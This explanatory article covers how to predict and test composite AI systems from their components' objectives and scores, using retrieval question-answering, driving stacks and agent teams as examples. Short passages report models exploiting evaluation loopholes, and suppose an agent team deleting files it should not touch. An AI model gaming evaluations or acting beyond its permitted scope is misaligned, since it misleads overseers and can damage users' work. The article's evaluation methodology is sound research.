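# Predicting a Composite AI System's Behaviour from Its Components' Training Objectives

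## Composite AI systems and what their components are trained for

A composite AI system consists of several interacting components, at least some of which are trained models. Much of what the public calls "an AI" fits this description. GPT-5 is a model, but ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The usual term in the technical literature is "compound AI system". Its usual definition comes from a 2024 BAIR blog post by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, which describes a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as several calls to models, search engines or other tools.

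Developers usually know a good deal about each component, such as what its training rewarded and how it scored on its own tests. This may not be enough to predict how the assembled system will behave, which matters to anyone who must approve a system based on evidence about its parts.

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, describe a composite system as a directed graph. Each node is a component that turns an input X into an output Y = f(X; Θ), where Θ stands for the component's settings. These can be numerical, such as the weights of a neural network, or textual, such as the prompt of a language model. The edges carry outputs from upstream components to downstream ones. Some components are not trained. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, distinguish trained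 models from algorithms, which route requests and combine results by fixed rules, and from tools such as databases and code interpreters. They also note that two systems with the same graph can differ in accuracy, speed and cost if they use different models.

### Three examples

The first example is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system that answers factual questions in two steps. A retriever searches a collection of documents and passes on the few passages that rank highest for the question. A language model, here called the generator, then writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. A trained retriever typically learns from questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, and it learns to rank those passages higher. Older retrievers such as BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, need no training. The generator is usually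 a model developed elsewhere. Its developers first trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in vast quantities of text. They then rewarded outputs that human raters preferred and, for mathematics and code, outputs that passed an automatic check.

The system's operator wants correct answers, and token-level F1 is a common measure of correctness. F1 = 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and r is the share of the reference's words that the system produced. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the system writes "physicist Marie Curie", p is 2/3, r is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The formula does not include passage relevance or next-token probability.

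*AuditKIT* (2026), a paper on evaluation software, reports both retrieval and answer scores for a demonstration on six questions. Two retrievers each passed three paragraphs per question to the same generator. One found 75% of the paragraphs that held the supporting facts and the other found 58%, but with either retriever the system got two of the six answers essentially right (F1 was 0.370 against 0.333). Moving the question from the end of the prompt to the beginning changed the answer scores but not the retrieval scores. Six questions are too few to rank the retrievers, as the paper acknowledges, but they are enough to show that retrieval quality and answer quality are separate measurements. One reason *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) offers for the difference is that a passage that looks relevant to a person may be of little use to a language model, while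 a passage far down the ranking may help it considerably.

A conventional driving system is a longer chain. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), an article by the director of onboard autonomy at General Motors, splits it into perception and prediction, motion planning, and vehicle control. The perception component turns camera images into boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, and is trained to reduce errors in the boxes' labels and positions. Engineers score it by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises what share of the real objects it finds and what share of its detections are real, averaged over object types. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that a detector trained this way treats all object types and locations equally. An error on a distant parked van therefore counts as much as an error on a child at the kerb.

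The prediction component forecasts where other road users will go. Its training raises the likelihood it assigns to the paths that people in recorded traffic actually took. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) warn in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* that this objective may favour road users who are easy to predict over those who behave in rare and dangerous ways, such as jaywalkers. The planner often learns by imitation, through training that reduces the distance between the path it proposes and the path a human driver took. Control may involve no learning.

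Evaluators judge the car by measures other than these. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of test events that end without an at-fault collision, road departure, traffic violation or stall. The review *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the usual measures into safety, compliance, efficiency and comfort. Some benchmarks combine these in a weighted sum, and violating a safety constraint generally sets the score for the whole scenario to zero.

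The third example is a team of language-model agents. An agent is a language model with added software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, use tools and work towards a goal over many steps. In a team, one agent might plan a program, a second write the code and a third review it. Lee and colleagues count such teams as compound systems and describe one, SiriuS, whose models are assigned roles such as "Physicist" and "Mathematician". Often the agents are copies of a single model, with the same training objectives (next-token prediction, human preference and checkable answers), and only their prompts give them different roles. The customer, however, judges the team by whether the finished program passes its tests.

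Rewards for checkable answers measure a model's own solutions, but a reviewer's job is to write comments that improve someone else's. Some developers do train on the team's result. SiriuS, for example, fine-tunes each role on exchanges that led to good final answers. Without such training, the components' training doesn't establish how the team will behave, including whether a team of individually aligned agents is itself aligned.

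### Why developers train the parts separately

A single neural network learns as a whole. Training software computes the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to find each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the error. This requires every step between that weight and the output to be differentiable. A search engine that returns three documents out of a million is not differentiable, and neither is a code interpreter or a decision tree. If a composite system contains such a part, no gradient from an error in the final answer passes back through it to the components before it.

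Organisational obstacles to training components together matter as much as mathematical ones. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a study of systems that may contain thousands of models, lists several. Different teams develop different models, and customers cannot alter models that belong to a cloud provider. Training data may sit in separate data centres. A personalisation model may need an update every few hours, but nobody can update a large language model that often. A widely used upstream model may serve hundreds or thousands of downstream ones, and its owner would have to weigh their competing demands in one objective. *Optimas* (2025), which presents a method for training components towards a shared goal, also notes that it is expensive to run an entire system each time a reward is needed.

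McAllister and colleagues observe that developers keep separate objectives for modules even where joint training is possible, because these objectives help with safety assurance, reduce the data needed or keep the system interpretable. Agarwal likewise notes that engineers can inspect and validate each stage of the classical driving stack on its own. He recommends training a shared core end to end while retaining readable perception outputs and hand-written guardrails on the planned path. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology, also describes components that are each optimised for a sub-task. These are companies' accounts of their own products, without measurements, but they suggest that separate objectives will not disappear from driving systems soon.

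Software engineers have good reason to expect this division of labour to work, because conventional programs consist of modules with specifications. A sorting routine's specification defines a correct output, so if a programmer replaces the routine with a faster one, every program that calls it still receives a correctly sorted list, only sooner. Improving a module in this way also improves the whole program.

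Learned models rarely come with such a guarantee, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a specification. One can require a depth-estimation model to be accurate, but no specification states which of its remaining errors a downstream pedestrian detector can tolerate. The detector may also depend on peculiarities of the depth estimates it was trained on, which is known as entanglement. *Optimas* similarly argues that individually well-optimised components can still work badly together, because the upstream component's training contains no information about which inputs work well downstream.

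### Four quantities

"Performance" can mean four different things in a composite system.

The training objective is the quantity that a component's training raises or lowers, such as a prediction error or a reward. The component score is the component's result on its own test, outside the system. It is related to the training objective but seldom identical to it. For example, an object detector trains on errors in its boxes, but its engineers report mean average precision (mAP). The in-system score is the component's result on the inputs it receives inside the running system. The system score is the whole system's result on the task people use it for. Lee and colleagues write it as the average of μ(Φ(q), m) over all queries q, where Φ(q) is the system's final answer, m is whatever a grader needs to check it, such as the reference answer, and μ is the grading rule.

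Suppose testers put 100 questions to a generator, supplying the right passage each time, and it answers 90 correctly. Its component score is 0.90. In the running system, the retriever finds the right passage for only 70 of the questions. The generator correctly answers 63 of those, plus 5 of the other 30 from what it learned in training, so its in-system score is 0.68. The same generator scores lower because its inputs are worse. Because the generator is last in the chain and is graded by the same rule as the system, 0.68 is also the system score. The retriever's in-system score is 0.70, but this measures the share of questions for which it finds the right passage, not the share answered correctly, so the two scores measure different things even when they are close.

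A component's score therefore describes its performance on a particular set of inputs. Wu and colleagues stress that a downstream model's inputs can change even when its test set does not, because the upstream models process the test examples first. Changing the cameras also changes a model's inputs. When Zhu and colleagues moved a publicly released detector to a vehicle with five differently arranged cameras, it reached an mAP for vehicles of only 0.041, even with the correct camera calibration. They then converted the images to resemble those of the original cameras and corrected for what the model had learned about camera position and frame rate. This raised the detector's mAP to 0.420 without changing its weights.

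Measuring a component inside the system also requires deciding what counts as correct. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for finding faults in particular modules of a driving system, tests whether the planned path collides with the objects that the upstream modules *detected*. If perception misses a pedestrian and the planner steers into her, the planner has made no error by this measure. This makes sense for assigning fault, but it means the planner can have a perfect in-system score even when the car collides with someone.

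A component's error can also have no effect on the system's score. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts two ways of testing a detector. The usual test compares the detector's output with the true scene and involves no planner. In the other, the car keeps driving and can replan. A detector that misses another car in one image may find it in the next, early enough for the planner to brake, but the miss still lowers the detector's mAP.

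An evaluator therefore wants more than one of these numbers. A system score alone shows that something failed but not which component to repair, a criticism *Position* (2026) makes of the tests for coding agents. The other numbers may be hard to get. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) predicts that isolating a system's core model will become increasingly impractical, because vendors often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be cleanly separable.

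### The gap that a single model already has

Even on its own, a model can behave in ways its developers did not intend, because its training objective captures only part of what they want. Developers want a language model to give true and useful answers, but training rewards answers that raters prefer or that pass a check. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, scoring well without doing what the evaluations were meant to measure.

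Zhu and colleagues measured such a gap in a planner that drives directly from the front camera, so a separate detector could not have caused it. They first trained the planner to imitate human driving, then rewarded it for the quality of each complete planned path. The score for planned paths rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but when the planner drove in simulation, its success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2% of events. The planner tended to start each plan about 0.7 metres per second too fast. This barely affected the reward, which graded the whole path, but the simulated car follows only about the first half second of each plan before the planner makes a new one, so the error recurred with every new plan. When the researchers applied the same reward to the driving that resulted from repeated replanning, success rose to 94.4%.

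The test used 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed on them, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Rewarding complete paths is also not always harmful. On NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, it raised the success rate from 88.3% to 89.6%.

Every trained part of a composite system can have a gap of this kind, and joining the parts adds another. Suppose the detector's objective captured everything we want from a detector, and the planner's objective captured everything we want from a planner that knows where all the objects are. The car might still drive badly, because nobody trained the planner on the detector's mistakes.

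## Stating a prediction and deciding what counts as a departure from it

If that car does drive badly, whether this is surprising depends on how well its components' results implied it would drive, which someone has to work out. Decoupling means that a system's result departs from what its components' objectives or scores predict, so the word has no meaning without a prediction.

Testers can easily mistake a predictable result for a departure. The generator in the earlier example scored 0.90 on its own test and 0.68 inside the system. A tester who knew beforehand how often the retriever finds the right passage, and how often the generator answers correctly without that passage, would have predicted this exact 22-point drop.

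To make a prediction that others can check, a forecaster specifies the version of the system, the questions or scenarios it will face, and how graders will mark the results. The forecaster gives a number with a margin of error, or at least a direction, and explains how the evidence supports it. The forecaster should also write the prediction down before the system runs, because developers often have several scores for each component, and afterwards it is tempting to pick the ones that agree with the result.

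*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), an account of running such systems for businesses for twelve months, describes a failed prediction about cold starts, the delays that occur when a model is not already loaded. The team assumed that a system of several models would take as long to start as its slowest model, as it would if all the models started at once and none had to wait for another. This assumption implied a definite start time, so measurements could contradict it. The paper reports that the delays instead compounded multiplicatively. The usual measurements for individual models, such as response time and error rate, had also failed to reveal system-level problems, so the team began to record the whole system's response time and each component's share of it.

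### What a prediction can rest on

A tester can predict a system's results from its components' training objectives, their component scores or their in-system scores. The system that retrieves passages and answers factual questions can be used to compare these three approaches. In question answering, the generator is often called the "reader" because it reads the passages and extracts an answer.

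If we know only what the retriever's and the reader's training rewarded, we cannot predict the share of correct answers, because we know in which direction training pushed each model but not how far each model got. At most we can predict the direction of a change, for example that training the retriever further will raise the share of correct answers. Even that prediction assumes that the passages people consider relevant are the ones that help the reader, and we have already seen reasons to doubt this.

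Component scores can yield a number, provided the tester also has a rule for combining them. Let c be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the needed passage, a the reader's accuracy with that passage, and b its accuracy without it. The forecast is then

S = c·a + (1 − c)·b.

In a constructed example, the retriever finds the needed passage for 80% of questions. The reader answers 90% of questions correctly when testers give it the passage and 20% when they don't. The forecast accuracy for the whole system is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The testers then run the system on 500 questions, and it answers 340 correctly, an accuracy of 0.68.

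The shortfall of 0.08 is very unlikely to be bad luck in the choice of questions. If the true rate were 0.76, the standard error of a score on 500 questions would be √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500), or about 0.019. The shortfall is about four standard errors, and chance would produce one this large less than once in ten thousand such tests.

This calculation treats the forecast as exact, but the component scores also come from finite tests. If the testers measured each of the three rates on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between forecast and result rises to about 0.025, and the shortfall is still about three standard errors. With 100 questions for each rate, the standard error is about 0.042, so the same eight-point gap is less than two standard errors and would be weak evidence of a departure.

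To find out what went wrong, the testers look at the passages the retriever supplied. The retriever found the needed passage for 400 of the 500 questions, matching its component score. On the other 100 questions, the reader got 20 right, which also matches its test. But on the 400 questions with the needed passage, the reader got only 320 right, or 80% instead of 90%. Putting this rate into the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is the system's score.

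The likely reason is that the testers had given the reader only the passage it needed, whereas the retriever delivers that passage alongside similar ones. The numbers in this example are invented, but *The Distracting Effect* (2025) showed that highly distracting passages can lower the quality of a language model's answers even when a relevant document is in the prompt. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that if the retriever finds most of the right information and the answers are still poor, the model may be receiving too much irrelevant material.

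Extra passages don't always do harm. *MUDDLE* (2026), a paper on how distracting material affects models' understanding of documents, cites earlier findings that the damage depends on how the irrelevant text relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents help. So a tester who knows only that the reader will receive messier inputs can't be sure which way the forecast will err.

The formula also assumes that the questions on which the retriever fails are no harder for the reader than the rest. Suppose they are harder. With the needed passage, the reader gets 95% right on the questions the retriever can handle and 70% on the others, which still averages 90%. Without it, the reader gets 22.5% and 10%, which still averages 20%. Even if distracting passages have no effect, the system will score 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, two points above the forecast. The component scores were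 accurate, but they were averages over all questions, whereas in the system the reader gets the needed passage only for the easier ones.

In-system scores avoid both problems, because they describe the reader on the inputs and questions it receives in the system. But if the testers take the 80% and the 20% from the same 500 questions, the formula must return 0.68, because it only adds 320 correct answers to 20 and divides by 500. The calculation is still useful for diagnosis, because it shows that the loss comes from how the reader handles passages that include the right one. It becomes a prediction when the testers measure these rates on one batch of questions and use them to forecast the score on a fresh batch. If they had measured the rates on an earlier batch and forecast 0.68 for these 500 questions, we could say that in-system scores predicted the system's score where component scores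 failed to.

Despite that success, in-system scores can't help someone decide whether to build the system, because they require a working one. They may also go out of date when a developer replaces the retriever, since the new one will supply different passages.

### Three kinds of departure

The eight-point shortfall is a departure in the level of the system's score. A score above the forecast is also a departure of this kind, and it too shows that the tester's reasoning missed something. Testers can detect these departures by forecasting the system's score from measurements of its components and comparing the forecast with a run of the whole system.

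The prediction that better components will give a better system can hold even when every forecast of the system's score is wrong. Suppose a new retriever finds the needed passage for 90% of questions, and the reader's component scores imply a system score of 0.83. If the reader's accuracy with the passage stays at 80% inside the system, the real score will be 0.74. This is 0.09 below the forecast but 0.06 above the old system's score, so the better retriever still improved the system.

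Now suppose the new retriever finds more of the needed passages because it returns longer lists, and the extra passages reduce the reader's accuracy to 70%. The system then scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, which is worse than before, even though the retriever improved on its own test.

To detect this, a tester can replace one component and measure the system again, or compare component scores with system scores across many versions. Retraining the downstream components after the replacement can also reveal a self-defeating improvement, which makes a downstream component worse even after retraining. If the prediction is based on objectives instead of scores, the relevant measure is factoredness, which is how often a change that raises a component's own objective also raises the system's. Someone choosing between two retrievers may need to know only which gives the better system, while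 someone deciding whether to release a medical assistant needs to know how accurate it will be.

A system can also do something that no component was trained or tested for. Predicting a score won't reveal this if the score doesn't cover the behaviour. The tester has to predict limits instead, such as "the agents will not change files outside the project folder", and then search for violations. For harmful behaviour, the appropriate test is whether components that are safe individually make a safe system. For information, the test is whether the components together provide information about an outcome that none of them provides alone, which is known as synergy.

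Before attributing a behaviour to the whole system, the tester should also look for it in the individual components. If a team of agents deletes a file that it shouldn't have touched, perhaps one of the agents would have done the same by itself and nobody had tested it for this. That would be a gap in the component tests, and combining the agents would not have caused the deletion.

The kind of departure can also depend on what the tester wrote down beforehand. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a proposed framework for testing the safety of language-model applications, cites a finding by An and colleagues that adding retrieval can make language models less safe. A tester who had predicted that the system would refuse harmful requests as often as its model does would record this as a wrong forecast of the level of refusals, while a tester who had considered only the accuracy of answers would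 record it as an unforeseen behaviour.

### The assumption behind staged testing

Engineers commonly test complex systems in stages, starting with single components and ending with the whole. ISO/IEC's international guidelines on testing AI-based systems, *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), list component, integration and system testing as separate levels. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain that this practice assumes assurance from each level carries over to the next, so testers need to examine only what the new level adds. They review 240 documented testing practices and consider whether these suit AI agents that would help commanders plan operations and allocate forces.

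Two conditions must hold for assurance to carry over in this way. First, a component's behaviour in tests must reliably predict its behaviour inside the system, with any differences limited and traceable to how engineers joined the parts. Second, testers must be able to work out the system's behaviour from the components' behaviour and their specified interactions. The retriever and reader failed the first condition, because the reader's accuracy with the needed passage fell from 90% to 80%. They met the second, because the formula gave the right answer once testers used the right rates.

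Richard and colleagues argue that teams of agents violate both. In conventional software, engineers specify the interface between two components during design, and testers can test each component against it. Between two agents, the interface consists of what the upstream agent writes during the run and how the downstream agent interprets it. The downstream agent therefore works from inputs that no tester gave it. If it retains information from earlier work, it also differs from the agent that the testers examined, and if several agents share a memory, a single change can shift the behaviour of all of them. Testers also cannot calculate the system's behaviour from specified interactions, because many interactions form only as the system runs.

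The paper describes four ways this complicates testing. One is emergence, where the system shows behaviour that testers can't trace to any particular component.

Another is joint inconsistency, where each component's output is valid but the outputs contradict one another. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, three agents separately model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for the same operation. Each agent's results are sound, but the three sets may assume different force positions and timetables. Testers who gave each agent a perfect score and multiplied the scores would forecast certain success, because the defect appears only when the results are combined.

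A mistake can also pass from agent to agent and seem more authoritative each time another agent repeats it. Whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the mistake itself.

Finally, the way engineers connect the components can affect results as much as the components themselves, so scores for the underlying models describe only part of the system.

Testing the whole team doesn't always solve the problem. Richard and colleagues point out that the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. The results may also be too noisy to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, and for seven of these the reported effects were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A tester who runs a team once and finds a departure from the forecast may therefore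 be seeing ordinary variation. The tester needs to run the same system several times and measure how much its results vary before attributing a difference to the way the agents work together.

Richard and colleagues infer these problems from the properties of agents and from descriptions of testing methods, and they acknowledge that they have not demonstrated them in operational tests. Their argument is also more persuasive for agents that write to each other in ordinary language and choose their own tools than for a fixed chain like the retriever and reader, where the designers know every connection. The main uncertainty in such a chain is how each component will handle the inputs it receives. Staged testing could work there if the testers took the reader's inputs from the real retriever.

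### What evaluators measure in practice

To compare a system with its components, an evaluator needs results for both, but research on agents seldom provides them. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (Souza and Machado, 2026) cites an analysis in which over 66% of studies rely "almost exclusively" on high-level accuracy or success rates. It proposes linking each component to the behaviour it produces and then to a suitable measure, such as the consistency of plans for a planning component. The three-page paper is a research plan and does not yet report results.

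The 66% comes from *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, a 2024 literature review by Xia, Lu and colleagues. Of the 134 academic studies they examined, 89 relied predominantly on aggregate measures such as the share of tasks completed, 29 assessed intermediate steps, and 16 did both. "Predominantly" is weaker than "almost exclusively". The main literature search dates from June 2024, so the figure may not describe more recent work.

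Xia and colleagues report the same counts of 89, 29 and 16 for a different classification, which separates studies of the model, studies of the system and studies of both. An overall success rate can describe either a model or a system, so identical counts for the two classifications would be a surprising coincidence, and the review doesn't explain them. We therefore can't tell whether the 89 studies lack component results or system results. Either way, only 16 of the 134 studies (12%) combine the two kinds of evidence that a comparison would require. Industry appears to do better, since 15 of the 27 tools, frameworks and platforms in the review combine them, but the review also repeats those counts for both classifications.

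Public rankings often list a system's result under the name of its model, which hides the contribution of everything else in the system. *Position*, whose authors work for the software company Tessl, lists nine entries from the ranking for Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. All nine use Claude Opus 4.6 but with different scaffolding, and their success rates range from 58.0% to 79.8%. A prediction based only on the model would be the same for all nine, so it would be wrong by at least ten points for at least one of them.

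Official guidance recommends testing both the whole system and its components. IMDA advises developers to test an application's final outputs and then its components, either in isolation or by comparing the application with and without them. Component tests are useful even when the outputs are satisfactory, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. For systems that retrieve information, IMDA also recommends recording what the retriever supplied for each question and checking whether the answer is based on it. This in effect measures the generator within the system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that a strong model score does not guarantee that a system built on the model is fit for use. It recommends component tests to find out why a system has underperformed.

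Neither the institute's guide nor IMDA's sections on component testing and retrieval define a measure of the gap between a system's actual result and the result predicted from its components. Removing a component shows how much it contributes to the system, but not whether the component's own score predicted that contribution. Singapore AISI also considers comparing test results between systems deployed in different settings an open problem.

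The international standards have no obvious definition of a gap between component and system results either. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) is a specification that covers both AI systems and their components. The table of contents of its final draft lists test levels, types of test and measures of test coverage, but has no heading for such a gap. A companion ISO/IEC specification covers verification and validation, including how AI components interact with the rest of a system, but its official summary doesn't mention a gap either. Other bodies also publish guidance, so a definition may exist elsewhere.

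A proposal by Richard and colleagues comes closest to a method for stating a prediction and measuring departures from it. They suggest comparing the assembled system's performance with the performance predicted from its agents' individual benchmark scores, to estimate how much of the result comes from the assembly. Testers would also vary how the agents are organised, to link a departure to a particular design choice. The proposal does not include a formula for turning the agents' scores into a prediction, so evaluators must supply their own, and two evaluators using different formulas can report different gaps for the same system.

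## Replacing one component and measuring the system again

An evaluator doesn't need such a formula to test whether improving one component improves the system. The evaluator swaps a component for a better one and compares the system's scores before and after. The prediction is only about direction, that a component which does better on its own test will not make the system worse.

### How to run a replacement test

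1. Measure the old component on its own test and the whole system on its task.
2. Measure the new component on the same component test, to confirm that it is better.
3. Put the new component into the system. Either leave the downstream components as they are, or retrain them on the new component's outputs.
4. Run the whole system again on the same tasks, with the same grading.
5. Run both versions several times, to learn how much the system's score varies when nobody has changed anything.

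If testers leave the downstream components alone in step 3, they learn what will happen on the day of the update. This matters to a company whose software calls a cloud provider's image-recognition service, because the provider may update its model while the company's software stays the same. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) warns that an update meant to improve the model can cause new errors in the software that calls such a service.

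If the testers retrain the downstream components, they learn how much the new component helps once the rest of the system has adapted to it. Retraining costs more, and it may be impossible when another company owns a downstream model. If the operator can't retrain a language model, the closest substitute is to rewrite its prompt to suit the new inputs.

Measuring the system before and after retraining the downstream components helps diagnose a drop in its score. If the score falls when the new component is added but recovers after retraining, the downstream components had probably adapted to the old component's errors, and retraining them with each update fixes the problem. If the score stays low after retraining, the team may be better off keeping the old component.

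Testers can do this before anyone has built a better component. They replace the component's outputs with correct ones, taken from measuring instruments or supplied by people, and measure how much the system would improve if the component were perfect.

### Self-defeating improvements

Wu and colleagues gave a name to the case where retraining doesn't help. Let v be an upstream model and w a model downstream of it, and let ℓ_v and ℓ_w be their losses on fixed tests, where lower is better. Engineers replace v with v′, then retrain w with the same learning method, which gives w′. The change is a self-defeating improvement if two conditions hold together:

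ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v), and

ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w) for at least one downstream model w.

In words, the replaced model's own loss does not rise, but the loss of some retrained downstream model does. (The formula printed in the paper puts an implication sign between the conditions and "≤" in the second, so an ordinary successful update would satisfy it. The paper's prose gives the definition above.)

The definition is broader than its name suggests, because it also covers a new model that only performs as well as the old one. It is met if just one downstream model gets worse. A depth estimator might feed both a car detector and a pedestrian detector, and a new version could help one and harm the other. Only a test of the whole vehicle can show whether it then drives worse.

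### Where the harm comes from

It may seem odd that better inputs could harm a model that has retrained on them. Wu and colleagues explain it by comparing the trained downstream model with three ideal ones:

- w* is the best possible model for the downstream task, with no obligation to use v's outputs.
- w† is the best possible model that works from v's outputs.
- w†_H is the best model of the type the engineers have chosen, such as a linear classifier, that works from v's outputs.

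The trained model w is usually worse than all three. Its excess loss, averaged over the data, is the sum of three gaps:

E[ℓ_w(w∘v) − ℓ_w(w*)] =
E[ℓ_w(w†∘v) − ℓ_w(w*)] (upstream error)
\+ E[ℓ_w(w†_H∘v) − ℓ_w(w†∘v)] (downstream approximation error)
\+ E[ℓ_w(w∘v) − ℓ_w(w†_H∘v)] (downstream estimation error).

Here w∘v means w applied to the outputs of v, and E is the average. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel, so if an update raises the downstream loss, at least one of the three gaps must have grown.

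For example, suppose w* makes errors in 5% of cases, w† in 9%, w†_H in 11% and the trained model in 14%. The trained model's excess of nine points over w* consists of four points of upstream error, two of approximation error and three of estimation error. A new upstream model then supplies better information, and w† improves to 7%. But a linear classifier can't use that information well, so w†_H worsens to 12% and the trained model to 15%. Upstream error has fallen to two points, but approximation error has risen to five, so the total excess is now ten.

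Upstream error grows when the new outputs are less useful to the downstream task, however well they score on the upstream test. This can happen because the two tests penalise different mistakes or concentrate on different cases. For example, an image model may separate cats from dogs better by representing all dogs alike, but that would make its outputs useless to a downstream model that has to tell breeds apart. Wu and colleagues cite related evidence from Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), who found that some training techniques raise image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, but make those networks worse when developers reuse them for other recognition tasks.

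Downstream approximation error grows when the upstream model's outputs contain the information the downstream model needs, but in a form it can't use. In an example by Wu and colleagues, the upstream model predicts a point on a plane for each case, and the downstream model separates two classes of points with a straight line. The new upstream model places its points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so the straight line misclassifies more points.

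Downstream estimation error comes from limited training data and imperfect training. In another of their examples, the downstream model can represent a suitable curved boundary both before and after the update, but after it the best boundary has a more complicated shape, and the six training examples are too few to find it.

Each gap needs a different fix. A new objective for the upstream model may reduce upstream error, a more flexible downstream model may reduce approximation error, and more training data may reduce estimation error. Nobody can measure the gaps directly in a real system, because the ideal models are unknown. Engineers have to change the training data or the type of model and infer from the result which gap has grown. Wu and colleagues leave proper diagnostic tools to future work.

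### Two upstream models whose errors cancel

When two upstream models u and v feed the same downstream model, the best version of v depends on which u it works with. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the upstream error again. Let v† be the best possible partner for u. The upstream compatibility error is the loss that results from using v instead of v†, and the remainder is what u would still cost with its ideal partner:

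upstream error = E[ℓ_w(w†∘(u, v)) − ℓ_w(w†∘(u, v†))] + E[ℓ_w(w†∘(u, v†)) − ℓ_w(w*)].

Suppose a downstream model has to estimate the gap between two parked cars, which are 30 and 36 metres away. Model u estimates the distance to the nearer car and model v the distance to the farther one. Camera tilt affects both estimates, so in some images both are 2 metres too high and in others both are 2 metres too low. The estimates are then either 32 and 38 metres or 28 and 34 metres, and subtracting them gives the correct gap of 6 metres in both cases.

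Engineers now replace u with a model that is always exact. It reports 30 metres, while v still reports 38 or 34, so subtraction gives a gap of 8 or 4 metres. Retraining the downstream model can't restore its old accuracy, because readings of 30 and 38 could mean either a gap of 6 metres with v reading too far or a gap of 10 metres with v reading too near. The old u and v worked well together because they shared an error, which subtraction cancelled. After the replacement, v's error no longer cancels, although v itself hasn't changed.

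An upstream model can also improve by becoming too similar to its partner. If u adopts the same predictions as a more accurate v, its own score rises, but the downstream model loses anything that only u detected. Wu and colleagues argue that these conditions arise in practice, though they concede that such examples may look contrived. For instance, one model may predict whether people will click on an advertisement and another whether they will buy the product. Nobody can buy without first clicking, so the two training targets depend on each other, and the predictions may too.

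### Better depth estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. An upstream model compares the left and right images and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and depth = C / disparity, where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. A fixed calculation turns the disparities into a cloud of points in space, and detectors use this cloud and the images to locate cars and pedestrians.

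The researchers trained two versions of the same upstream network. The old version minimised errors in depth and the new one minimised errors in disparity. Training on depth errors puts more weight on distant points, because the same disparity error causes a larger depth error when an object is farther away. With C = 400, underestimating disparity by one pixel adds about 0.3 metres to the estimated depth of an object 10 metres away, whose disparity is 40 pixels, and 4.4 metres to that of an object 40 metres away, whose disparity is 10 pixels.

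The new version did better on the component test, as expected, with an average disparity error of 1.21 against 1.28. The researchers then retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version's outputs, using KITTI, a public collection of driving images. They scored the detectors by average precision for three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better. They also supplied the true disparities, to see how the detectors would perform with a perfect upstream model.

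| What the detector finds | Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, after training on nearby ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
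| Pedestrians, after training on nearby ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors got slightly worse, probably because most cars in the data are far away, where the old disparity model was more accurate. Its average error was 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond that, while the new model's was about 1.2 at every distance. (The paper's caption for these numbers states the reverse, but the numbers agree with the main text.) This is an increase in upstream error, because the new model's test gave credit for accuracy at distances that matter less for detecting cars.

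That reasoning can't explain the pedestrian results. The researchers tested pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better, yet Point-RCNN's score dropped by almost seven points. They suspected the distant pedestrians in the training data. The new model's outputs for these were noisier, which may have made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance. When they removed the distant pedestrians from training, the new disparity model gave better results than the old one with both detectors. So the harm came from a downstream approximation or estimation gap.

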